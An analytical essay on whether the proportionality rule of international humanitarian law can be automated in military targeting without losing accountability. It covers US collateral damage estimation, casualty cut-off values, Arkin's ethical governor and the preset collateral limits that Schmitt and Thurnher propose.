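# Can Proportionality Judgments in Targeting Be Automated Without Losing Accountability?

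## The proportionality rule and what automating it would mean

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It bans attacks on civilians but allows some attacks on military targets that are expected to kill civilians as well. A commander may, for example, bomb a munitions factory knowing that some of the civilians who work there will probably die. Under the proportionality rule, such an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. Armed forces already use software to find targets and estimate harm. How much more of the judgement software could take over, and who would then answer for a wrong result, depends first on what the law requires.

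### The rule and its parts

States first put the rule into a treaty in 1977, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b), as printed in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, covers any attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries to civilians, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats this wording and requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching such an attack.

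The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but the rule still binds them as customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, concluded that state practice had made the rule customary in both wars between states and civil wars. France voted against Article 51 at the negotiating conference, arguing that the paragraph was so complex that it would hamper defence against an invader, but entered no reservation to it when ratifying the Protocol. Some doubt remains about whether the customary rule matches the treaty word for word. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, assumes that it does.

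Harm is incidental when it comes from an attack aimed at a lawful military target. An attack aimed at civilians breaks a different rule, and no advantage can excuse it. "Expected" harm includes much more than the direct effects of the blast. On Gillard's reading, the attacker must count harm that would not occur without the attack and that a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen. If a strike on a power station stops the pumps at a water treatment plant, the resulting disease counts, provided each step was foreseeable. If the enemy shoots prisoners in revenge for the strike, those deaths do not count, because they do not come from the strike's physical effects. Foreseeable harm that is unlikely still counts, but it carries less weight.

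The rule treats military advantage more strictly than civilian harm, which can count even when it results from several causal steps. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 factsheet written for cyber operations, explains that "concrete" excludes speculative or general benefits, and that "direct" excludes benefits that are remote or depend on some intervening event. Political gains and damage to civilian morale do not count as military advantage.

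Planners may, however, count a strike's contribution to a larger operation as part of its military advantage. In 1944 the Allies bombed targets around Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy, and those raids make little sense when judged one at a time. Gillard insists that anyone who counts the advantage across the larger operation must count the harm across it too. A program that scored each strike separately would rate a diversionary raid as nearly worthless, so somebody has to specify which operation the raid belongs to.

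No treaty defines "excessive", and Henderson and Reece observe in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* that courts have done little to explain the rule's key terms. Military manuals mostly offer easy cases. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city would be excessive, but an air strike on an ammunition depot with one farmer ploughing beside it would not. Gillard calls the standard "wide but not indeterminate" and finds no indication that the imbalance must be large for an attack to break the rule. The corresponding war crime in the statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower because it requires harm that is "clearly excessive".

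### Verification and precautions come first

Proportionality is the last of several tests. Under Article 57, those planning an attack must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must then take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Only the harm that would remain after those steps is weighed against military advantage.

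Suppose a commander wants to destroy an arms store beside a market. A large bomb at noon might kill twenty people, and a smaller one at night might kill one. If the night attack is feasible and would also destroy the store, the commander may not choose noon and then argue that the store was worth twenty lives. The noon attack fails at the precautions stage, even if it would have passed the proportionality comparison. Software that weighed twenty deaths against the store without checking for a night option could produce a defensible finding that the noon attack was proportionate and miss that it was already unlawful.

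How much effort counts as feasible is a judgement. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, reports that "feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Giving analysts longer to check each target, for example, means the same number of analysts will clear fewer targets. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could put a civilian in the line of fire, from deciding which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets to finding the right building on the day of the attack. During the Kosovo war, the attackers hit the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because they had mistaken it for a different building, so even a careful weighing of harm against advantage beforehand would have been about the wrong place.

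The duty also continues after an attack is ordered. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. For example, a pilot who finds a crowd in a yard that the plan showed as empty must reassess whether to attack.

### What a reasonable commander would have decided

Because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, reviewers judge an attack on the information the attacker had, or could reasonably have obtained, at the time of the decision. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it killed many people whose presence nobody could have foreseen, or unlawful even if by luck it killed no one. An attacker who has more information than could reasonably have been required must still use all of it.

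The decision is reviewed against the standard of a reasonable commander, which comes from criminal cases. In its judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor had already used the standard of a "reasonable military commander". It accepted that officers with different training and combat experience might disagree in close cases, but thought that many would agree where the harm was clearly out of proportion.

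Lawyers still disagree about how objective this standard is. At a 2016 expert meeting held by the ICRC and Université Laval, one participant called it inherently subjective, and another replied that the law cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation. Some participants suggested that a court trying an individual has to consider, in part, that person's state of mind, whereas the warring party's obligation is more objective. The participants also noted that the rule binds every soldier, although rank and role affect what is reasonable for a given person.

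This standard does not rule out computer assistance. A program's casualty forecast is one more piece of information, and a reviewer would ask whether the commander was reasonable to rely on it, given what they knew or should have found out about its errors. The standard is harder to apply when no commander considered the particular attack.

### Where the judgement falls in the targeting cycle

Large armed forces spread this work across a staff. US doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) published as Joint Publication 3-60, organises it as a joint targeting cycle of six phases, and NATO uses a closely similar one. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives their names, and Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sketches what happens in each:

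1. End state and commander's objectives: commanders define the goals of the operation.
2. Target development and prioritisation: staff identify, verify and rank possible targets.
3. Capabilities analysis: planners assess the options for a strike and how well each would work. Forecasts of civilian harm, which armed forces call collateral damage estimation, feed into this phase.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment: the commander approves targets and allocates aircraft, artillery or other forces to them.
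5. Mission planning and force execution: the assigned unit plans the attack in detail and carries it out.
6. Targeting assessment: staff evaluate the results and adjust later operations.

The phases overlap and loop back. Proportionality is most obviously part of phase 4, but the assessment depends on earlier phases. The objectives set in phase 1 largely determine a target's value, and phases 2 and 3 provide the target's identity and the likely harm. The assessment continues through phase 5 because of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The same rule applies to targets that appear during fighting, though the people deciding have less time and information.

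Dorsey finds that AI tools are entering the targeting cycle mainly in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution, which come before and after the commander's decision. An officer can keep the formal power to approve a strike while software supplies most of what the officer knows about it.

### Four tasks in one judgement

It helps to take the judgement apart, because the word "automate" can mean something different for each piece.

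Predicting civilian harm is an empirical task. It involves questions such as how many people will be in a building when it is struck, how far fragments will fly, and whether a hospital will lose power. These questions have answers, even if nobody knows them at the time, and investigators can later compare a forecast with what happened.

Valuing the military advantage is only partly empirical. Engineers can estimate the chance that a given bomb will destroy a bridge, but the value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, the enemy's alternatives and whether a crossing is due tomorrow or next month. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, prosecutors argued that the value of a target must be discounted by the likelihood of neutralising it, and the weight of civilian harm by the likelihood of that harm. A program can easily apply these discounts once it has a value to start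 from.

Military advantage and civilian harm have to be compared without a common unit. Gillard calls them incommensurable and adds that civilian harms also need to be weighted against each other, so that destroying homes, for instance, counts for more than destroying business premises because it drives people out. In Gillard's account, estimation procedures inform the comparison but do not settle whether the harm would be excessive, which "cannot result from the application of a mechanical formula". The comparison is still possible, since human rights courts also balance unlike things, such as a restriction on someone's rights and national security. The main dispute is whether a person has to make it.

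Deciding whether to attack is another separate act. A finding that the harm would not be excessive permits an attack but does not require one. Commanders turn down lawful strikes, and governments often set limits stricter than the law. In 2010, for example, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan told commanders to determine that no civilians were present before approving an air strike. Whoever decides to attack also commits force and takes on the legal duties that go with it.

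A machine can do some of these tasks without the others. Software might forecast casualties and leave the rest to an officer. It might also compare its forecast with a casualty ceiling that officers chose months earlier, in which case the officers made the value judgement. A weapon that attacks any radar matching a stored signature makes the final selection itself, but it may not forecast civilian harm or estimate the radar's military value. If anyone made the proportionality judgement, it was the person who launched the weapon into that area at that time.

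This is roughly the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets and options for the people who decide, and Wolf includes that human decision in the definition. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A UN expert group's draft text of November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, uses the phrase "without intervention by a human user". We can infer little from the label a system carries about how much of the judgement a person performs. Dorsey warns that people have underrated the influence of decision-support systems because they assume a human will catch the errors. A separate dispute, over what diplomats and campaigners call meaningful human control, concerns how much human understanding and influence is enough.

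### Four senses of accountability

"Accountability", like "automate", can mean several things. In its narrowest sense it means criminal liability, where a court convicts a person of a war crime. Conviction is difficult because prosecutors must prove both what the accused knew and that the harm was clearly excessive.

Military discipline can address carelessness that falls short of a crime. Article 43 of the Protocol requires armed forces to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces compliance with the law of war. A commander can use such a system to relieve, reprimand or retrain the person responsible.

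A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. The experts at the ICRC meeting gave the example of an officer who is appointed to a post beyond his or her training and then orders a disproportionate attack. Inexperience might reduce the officer's guilt, but not necessarily the responsibility of the party that made the appointment. The same reasoning seems to apply to a state that fields software its officers have not learned to question.

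Finally, victims and the public may want a truthful explanation of who was killed, what the attackers believed and why they went ahead. The law gives this less support. Article 32 refers to the right of families to know the fate of their relatives, but it is one of the rules on missing and dead persons and does not cover the reasoning behind a strike. The ICRC's background paper for the meeting mentions a proposal that warring parties record their proportionality decisions and release the records after some years so that outsiders could review them. Much of the intelligence behind such decisions is classified.

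An army can satisfy one of these demands and fail another, as when it disciplines an operator but the family never learns why their house was on the list. Automation could also make one demand easier to meet and another harder. With a complete log of a program's inputs and outputs, investigators might explain a strike better than they could from an officer's memory, but they might also find that nobody involved had understood enough to be guilty of a crime.

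## How armed forces already estimate civilian harm

Armed forces already use a set procedure for part of the proportionality judgement. Before planned air and artillery strikes, US analysts carry out collateral damage estimation (CDE), which combines measurements on overhead images with look-up tables and needs no computing beyond a calculator. If planners cannot keep civilians outside the weapon's range of effects, the procedure ends with an estimate of the number of casualties.

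The 2009 and 2015 versions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* are public. The 2009 version replaced a 2007 manual, and the 2015 version followed a 2012 update. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a newer version E, dated 31 July 2024, and the lettering implies that versions C and D came in between. The 2026 course still teaches the same five levels under the same names, so the 2015 text is probably a good guide to the current structure, although the tables and approval rules may have changed. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and a NATO school, use the same course material.

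The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, reduces the method to five questions:

1. Can the attacker positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon?
3. Would a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
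4. If not, how many civilians will the attack injure or kill?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts reach the answers by working through the five levels, each of which gives a result of "low" or "high". A low result normally ends the analysis and comes with conditions on the strike, such as using a particular type of bomb. If the result is high, the analyst moves on to a more detailed level.

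### Validating the target and checking the no-strike list

At Level 1, the analyst confirms that someone else has positively identified the target, which means "reasonable certainty" that it is a legitimate military target. Every later step depends on this identification, and the analysis stops without it. Both versions of the instruction state that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The detailed calculations at the later levels therefore address what the US military itself considers the less common source of these incidents.

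The analyst then outlines the target on an image, confirms that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and checks whether it also serves civilians. A power station that supplies both an army base and a town is "dual-use", and any dual-use target needs a casualty estimate. Next, the analyst searches the surrounding area for civilian buildings, chemical plants, dams and other hazards. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required images less than 90 days old, or less than 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 text, an analyst without an image from the past 90 days must tell the commander about the additional risk.

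The search starts from the no-strike list, a register of protected places that each regional command maintains in a national intelligence database. Category I contains the most sensitive places, including hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Category II covers homes, markets, public utilities, banks and food stores and, as a precaution, any building whose function is unknown. The list includes only the places people have entered, so analysts must also check the images for protected places that are missing from it.

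A listed place can lose its protection. For example, a hospital becomes a lawful target if an enemy stores weapons in it and ignores a warning to stop. Under the 2009 text, normally only the regional commander or a designated representative could change a place's status, with exceptions for urgent targets and for troops under fire from the building.

### Collateral effects radii

The first four levels rely on the collateral effects radius, which is the distance from the aimpoint or the edge of the target within which a weapon poses an unacceptable risk to civilians. Analysts draw this radius on the image. If no civilian building or gathering place falls inside it, the estimate is low.

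People set the thresholds by choosing how much risk is acceptable. For Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a less than 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. For Level 4, it is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast. Level 4 uses building damage because civilians are assumed to be indoors, where collapsing walls are the main danger.

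The radius also allows for inaccuracy. Delivery error is the radius within which 90 per cent of munitions should land around the aimpoint. Target location error is the radius that contains the target's true position 90 per cent of the time. The tables combine the two as follows:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

With a hypothetical delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. The published radius includes both this error and the reach of the weapon's fragments, debris or blast. It therefore covers a bomb that lands slightly off its aimpoint and coordinates that are slightly wrong, but not accurate coordinates for the wrong building.

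A low result means that the remaining risk is below a threshold, not that it is zero. The Joint Staff's slides obscure this difference. Their summary table lists "no" for casualties at each of Levels 1 to 4, although the instruction allows up to a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound at the edge of the radius.

### Choosing the weapon and fuze

The levels differ mainly in how much the analyst specifies about the attack. The table follows the 2015 version, and its entries for Levels 2 to 4 describe precision-guided weapons.

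| Level | What the analyst tests | What a low result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | One radius that covers almost every conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General | The largest radius for the class of guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering | The radius for one warhead and fuze setting | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4. Refined | The radius for that warhead against the type of building nearby | That warhead, normally with a delay fuze |
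| 5. Casualty | The number of people likely to be hurt | The weapon already chosen, sometimes only at certain times |

The fuze greatly affects the harm a bomb causes. A bomb that explodes on the surface throws fragments in all directions. A bomb with a delay fuze buries itself in the ground or enters the target building before exploding, so the earth or walls absorb most of the fragments. Debris from the crater then becomes the main hazard to people outside. An air burst reduces blast damage to buildings but increases the danger to anyone in the open.

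Planners can also move the aimpoint away from a civilian building, account for a wall or other structure that would shield it, or choose the direction of attack. Direction matters because most of a warhead's lethal effects go forward along its path. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required analysts to specify a direction for guided bombs at Level 4. By 2015 this was only a recommendation.

Each restriction can make an attack less effective or more dangerous for the attacker. A delay fuze may spoil the intended effect on the target, and a fixed direction of attack may take an aircraft over air defences. The method treats these effects as increased risk to the mission and to friendly forces, which commanders are expected to balance against the risk to civilians.

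Levels 2 to 4 help meet the legal duty to take precautions in attack, because they make planners look for a less harmful method before anyone estimates casualties. But planners can stop the analysis at the first low result, even if other feasible steps would reduce the risk further.

### The casualty estimate

Level 5 applies when civilians remain inside the radius after the earlier levels. It is also compulsory for dual-use targets, for targets where the enemy is using civilians as involuntary human shields, and where planners cannot avoid the risk of a chemical release or similar hazard. For each affected building or outdoor area, the analyst calculates:

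casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst takes the number of people from a population density table for the country or region. The table has separate rows for schools, restaurants, hospitals, warehouses and so on, and it distinguishes three kinds of single-family home by wealth and setting. Each row has figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Regional commands are responsible for the tables, and under the 2015 text they send their requirements to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. If surveillance gives a better figure for a particular building, the analyst uses that instead, but only while the surveillance continues.

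The casualty factor stands for the share of those people who are likely to be hurt. It is either 1.0, for people outdoors and any building that extends into the inner half of the radius, or 0.25, for a building that extends only into the outer half.

In an invented example, a four-storey block of flats, 100 feet long and 60 feet wide, stands near a weapons store. It has 24,000 square feet of floor space, 6,000 of which lie in the outer half of the radius. The table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 8 by night, when more residents are at home.

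- Day: 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 casualties
- Night: 6 × 8 × 0.25 = 12 casualties

If one corner of the block reached into the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor would rise to 1.0 and the estimates to 24 and 48. Moving the aimpoint by a few feet could quadruple the estimates, even though the danger to the residents would change only gradually.

The analyst adds up the results for all affected buildings, includes any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from chemical releases or floods, and rounds up to a whole number. The total covers the injured as well as the dead.

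Some of the counting rules are policy choices. Under the 2009 text, everyone in a dual-use building counted as a casualty, even if only a small part of it lay within the radius, unless intelligence gave a better figure. Under the 2015 text, only the part of the building inside the radius counts. For a strike on one end of a large factory, that change could lower the estimate considerably without making anyone safer.

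### The casualty cut-off value

The commander then compares the total with the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Under the 2015 instruction, the president or the secretary of defense sets this number for each operation. If they do not, regional commanders may set their own.

Suppose the cut-off in the invented example is 10, between the daytime estimate of 6 and the night-time estimate of 12. Under the 2015 rules, the target remains "low", with the restriction "Day attack only". It becomes "high" only if every estimate exceeds the cut-off, as they would if the cut-off were 5. The strike would then need approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

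With a cut-off of 15, both estimates would pass, so the procedure would not restrict the timing. The commander would see both figures and would still have to consider the safer time under the duty to take precautions.

The cut-off value determines who must consider a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. An attack expected to cause six casualties could be excessive if the target were a single parked supply truck, while one expected to cause twelve could be lawful if it would stop a major offensive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a way to accommodate policy limits beyond the law's requirements, and add that it "should not be construed as state practice with respect to customary international law", meaning that the United States does not want other governments or courts to treat its procedure as evidence of what the law demands.

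A preset number can still influence people's judgment. A commander who is authorized to approve strikes with up to ten expected casualties may come to regard nine as acceptable without asking what the target is worth. The US military reportedly removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and Israel reportedly used numerical allowances in Gaza. The 2026 US course still includes the casualty worksheet, but the syllabus does not specify what commanders now compare the total with. Removing a general cut-off from doctrine would not necessarily stop a government from setting a number for a particular operation.

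### What the method leaves out

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed what the estimate does not account for. The main exclusions are:

- Weapons that malfunction, unknown delivery errors, and changes that a pilot or other operator makes to the planned delivery.
- Civilians whose presence nobody could predict with reasonable certainty, such as "cars passing on roads, people walking down the street".
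- Secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel.
- The extra rounds that artillery crews fire to mark a target or adjust their aim.
- Differences in ground and climate. The tables assume soft soil and rolling terrain, and the effects can reach much further on flat, open ground.

The method also does not apply to nuclear weapons, and it is not required for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon, although the proportionality rule applies to all of these weapons.

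Analysts must still count people in the open if intelligence can predict that they will be there, as with rush-hour traffic, a football match or a parade. The method excludes only passers-by whose presence can't be predicted, such as a family that happens to drive past, but a busy city nearly always has some.

Secondary explosions were not on the 2009 list of exclusions but had been added by 2015, with the explanation that such damage "cannot be consistently measured or predicted" and a reminder to commanders to remain aware of the additional risk. The exclusion matters legally because an attacker who bombs an ammunition store can foresee that the ammunition may explode. A commander who treats the estimate as the total expected harm would therefore leave foreseeable harm out of the proportionality judgment.

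The worksheet also does not count people who die later because a strike cut off their water or electricity, and it does not put a value on damaged property. Under the 2015 rules, a strike that will unavoidably damage a civilian power line is still rated "low" if nothing else civilian is at risk, even though that damage counts under the proportionality rule.

Other features push the estimate upwards. The tables round the radii up and use standard maximum densities for special events. Only a comparison with actual deaths could therefore show whether the estimates run too high or too low. The final figure also comes without a margin of error. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present it as a precise "casualty count", but a single whole number on a briefing slide can easily look like one.

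### Software and approval

Software has helped with these estimates for many years. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two tools, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. The current course uses DCiDE (Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation) and supporting imagery. The published syllabus does not describe how DCiDE works. The 2015 instruction says that such tools need accurate positions for the places on the no-strike list, and warns that several common sources of coordinates are too imprecise for them. A building missing from the list or plotted in the wrong place could therefore lead to a wrong result even if the software works perfectly.

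The Joint Targeting School still expects analysts to be able to work without such a tool. Its introduction to automation lasts an hour, comes after the exams and is not tested. Students have 90 minutes for the practical exam if they use an electronic format or worksheet, and 105 minutes if they use a calculator. In 2009 a student's casualty estimate had to fall within 10 per cent of the approved answer. That standard measures how consistently analysts apply the method, but the approved answer may still differ from the harm a real strike would cause.

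A certified analyst normally produces the estimate, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. The commander must also hear the assumptions and uncertainties behind the steps taken to reduce harm. When time is short, an aircrew or a forward observer may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The 2015 text describes this as a degraded form of the method that can increase risk. Under that text, commanders should ensure that someone in the approval chain is a certified analyst.

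The approval rules can vary within a single war. According to the Joint Staff's slides, US rules of engagement governed strikes by US aircraft in Afghanistan, and other rules governed strikes by allied aircraft. Two strikes with the same casualty estimate could therefore need approval from different people if one used a US aircraft and the other an allied one.

### From body counts to casualty worksheets

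The US military's reliance on numbers in targeting goes back at least to the Vietnam War. Under Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, the Pentagon tracked progress through figures such as enemy dead and aircraft sorties. From 1967, US advisers also filled in regular reports on thousands of Vietnamese hamlets, and computers turned their answers into security ratings. The body counts became notorious because units were rewarded for reporting more dead, and some of the people counted as enemy fighters were civilians. In the same decade, the US armed services set up a joint technical group to standardise data on what their weapons could destroy, and that group now produces the collateral effects tables. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the secretary of defense's approval for air strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They reportedly asked more than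 50 times and received it every time. The 2009 instruction merged a 2007 manual on estimating damage and casualties with a separate policy on no-strike lists. The military had gone from counting to measure success after a battle to counting to limit harm before a strike, but in both cases an easily reported figure could displace a harder judgement.

### How much of the judgement the procedure covers

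The procedure turns most of one task, predicting civilian harm, into rules for measuring and multiplying that a computer could follow. People still supply much of the input, such as the outline of the target, the type of building next door and reports of who comes and goes.

It does not attempt to value the military advantage. No level includes a table or formula for what destroying the target would achieve.

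The fifth basic question is whether the harm would be excessive compared with the advantage, and whether a higher commander needs to decide. But when the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain which questions Level 5 answers, they repeat only the part about the higher commander. The last step in the flow chart is likewise to compare the casualty estimate with the cut-off value. The instruction restates the proportionality rule nearby and leaves the commander to apply it using other information.

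The decision to attack also stays with a commander, and the procedure helps determine which one. A program could carry out every step correctly, producing a casualty estimate and identifying who had to approve the strike, without any information about the target's military value.

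## The case for writing the test into software

The US casualty worksheet has no line for a target's military value. People who want to automate more of the judgement think commanders can set that value in advance. Officers and lawyers would decide how much civilian harm each type of target could justify, programmers would turn their answers into rules, and a machine would apply the rules the same way every time.

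The case rests on a comparison with human soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asks whether it is so hard to believe that robots could "treat us more humanely in the battlefield than we do each other". Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two American specialists in the law of war, make the legal argument in *Out of the Loop*: "Neither the human nor the machine is held to a standard of perfection." The law requires reasonable decisions. If a program would decide at least as well as a reasonable commander, then requiring a person to decide could lead to more civilian deaths.

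### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009, Arkin's laboratory worked out what such a program might look like, with US Army funding. An early press report, Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), described a "machine-ready algorithm for ethical behavior". The design's central component is the ethical governor, named after the device that stops a steam engine running too fast. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it can pass, change or block the proposal.

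The governor works from a list of constraints. Each one is a logical statement, stored with a plain-language explanation and a note of its origin. Prohibitions from the law of war apply on every mission, while the rules for a particular mission include obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". One prohibition, for example, becomes true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Sensors and intelligence reports supply the facts, and the governor then runs through a series of checks:

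1. A commander has authorised force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. The robot is certain enough of the target's identity. People set the required level of certainty before the mission.
3. No prohibition is true.
4. At least one obligation is true. Arkin did not want a robot to kill merely because it was allowed to.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point would keep the expected harm acceptable.

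The last check is proportionality. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and goes through the release points where it would work. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, estimates the harm from each of the others and keeps the lowest figure. It then looks up the result in a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. Necessity level 1 allows only attacks with no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. If the damage is too great, the program tries the next weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it does not fire.

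Arkin's team ran the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the landmark prohibition blocked the attack. The test was modelled on a 2006 incident in which US forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another test, the drone found a convoy with a necessity level of 2. A hospital and a block of flats were close by, and a taxi stood to the south. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it cleared the attack.

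The program followed its rules correctly in the taxi case. Whether the attack would have been lawful depends on the designers' decision to treat the deaths of a taxi's occupants as "low" damage when the target is a small convoy. The designers described the table's values as purely hypothetical, and an army would have to replace them with real ones. It would also have to change the row for level 5, which permits every category of damage for the most important targets, because the proportionality rule can forbid an attack on even a very valuable target if it would kill too many civilians. The team also assumed that a robot could reliably tell fighters from civilians, which robots of the time could not do.

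### Where the legal judgement enters the calculation

An invented example shows which numbers matter. Suppose a program can attack a missile launcher with three different weapons.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 6 |
| B | 0.85 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Its programmers require at least a 0.8 chance of success, which rules out C. The program then selects B because it causes less harm than the other remaining option. Finally, it compares B's two expected deaths with a cap, and would allow the attack if the cap were 3 but forbid it if the cap were 1. The program does the same arithmetic in both cases, so the person who chose the cap made the proportionality judgement.

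The required success rate also contains a judgement, in this case about precautions. By setting it at 0.8, the programmers decided that a commander should give up ten percentage points of success to spare four lives. If they had set it at 0.9, only A would have remained, and a cap of 3 would have stopped the attack.

The order of the steps also matters. Arkin's published algorithm tries the most effective weapon first and stops as soon as one passes. With a cap of 8, it would choose A and never evaluate B, although B would spare four people. If B was good enough for the mission, that choice would probably breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Programmers could fix this by having the algorithm compare all the weapons before choosing one, and supporters can fairly point out that a mistake like this is easier to find in code than in an officer's thinking.

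### Accepting responsibility before a mission

In a chapter for a UN disarmament publication, Arkin describes autonomy as just delegating to a machine that a person has programmed, with a human still in the loop "at the highest level". The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous robot did. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) agree that somebody must be held responsible, and they built a prototype "responsibility advisor" to establish who.

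Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military identification number and date of last training, then picks from a list of missions that a commander has approved. The advisor displays the obligations to use force one at a time, in plain text and with news reports of similar cases, and the operator has to accept each obligation. It then does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

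One operator can stop the robot from firing, immediately and without giving reasons, but making it fire after the governor has refused takes two people. Ideally these are the operator and their immediate superior, and both must first read and acknowledge each rule they would be breaking. The system then reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave out the override to fire, so that the system can only err "on the side of not firing". They also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate the rules into code.

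The evidence that this works is thin. In the reported test, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The team was still studying whether the advisor made anyone follow the law more closely. A typed name does give investigators someone to start with, which they lack after many strikes. But an operator who accepted "Enemy convoys must be engaged" has not considered the taxi that later turns up beside a convoy. Arkin and colleagues concede that the advisor will not solve every problem of responsibility.

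### Putting a value on the target

Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a weapon could be programmed to do something similar to the collateral damage estimation that armed forces already carry out, because that estimation uses objective data and set calculations. Existing software already does part of this. According to Vestner's *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024), the US tool DCiDE estimates the number of non-combatants and can predict what sort of people are in an area from the types of vehicle there.

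But Schmitt and Thurnher accept that somebody still has to judge the military advantage, which changes with the campaign. Destroying a command post in a strike that kills five civilians gains more at the start of a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. A tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far behind the lines. Any fixed table of target values will therefore be wrong some of the time.

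Schmitt and Thurnher answer that people can set the value and keep it up to date. A commander would give the weapon a maximum level of collateral damage, X, for a tank, having already judged that X generally complies with the proportionality rule. If nobody can change X during the mission, it has to be very conservative. They think that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and that a commander who thought even one was too many would not use the weapon. If X is adjustable, staff could set it just before launch or change it remotely while the weapon is searching. Later systems might adjust X themselves, for example by raising it for a tank in a large concentration or by considering whether the tank is heading towards the front.

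By their account, nobody had yet developed such algorithms in 2013. They expected people to keep making the real proportionality decision for the immediate future, by launching the weapon into a particular area, programming it or revising its instructions, and held those people fully responsible for the result.

This reply is convincing when the changes are slow or the weapon can detect them. Sensors can detect which way a tank is driving, but not that headquarters has called off the offensive the tank was threatening. An officer has to realise that X is now too high and send the weapon a new figure over a link the enemy may be jamming. Limits for single targets also add up. A weapon with a limit of one civilian death per tank could kill thirty civilians while destroying thirty tanks without ever exceeding it, and the law might treat the whole engagement as one attack. Commanders would therefore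 also need to set a limit for the whole engagement.

Researchers have done little work on writing the proportionality test into software. Maathuis, a computer scientist at the Open University of the Netherlands, observes (2026) that existing models often treat proportionality as a fixed threshold, although the phase of the campaign and how the population is distributed can change whether an attack is proportionate.

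### Judging the risk when switching a system on

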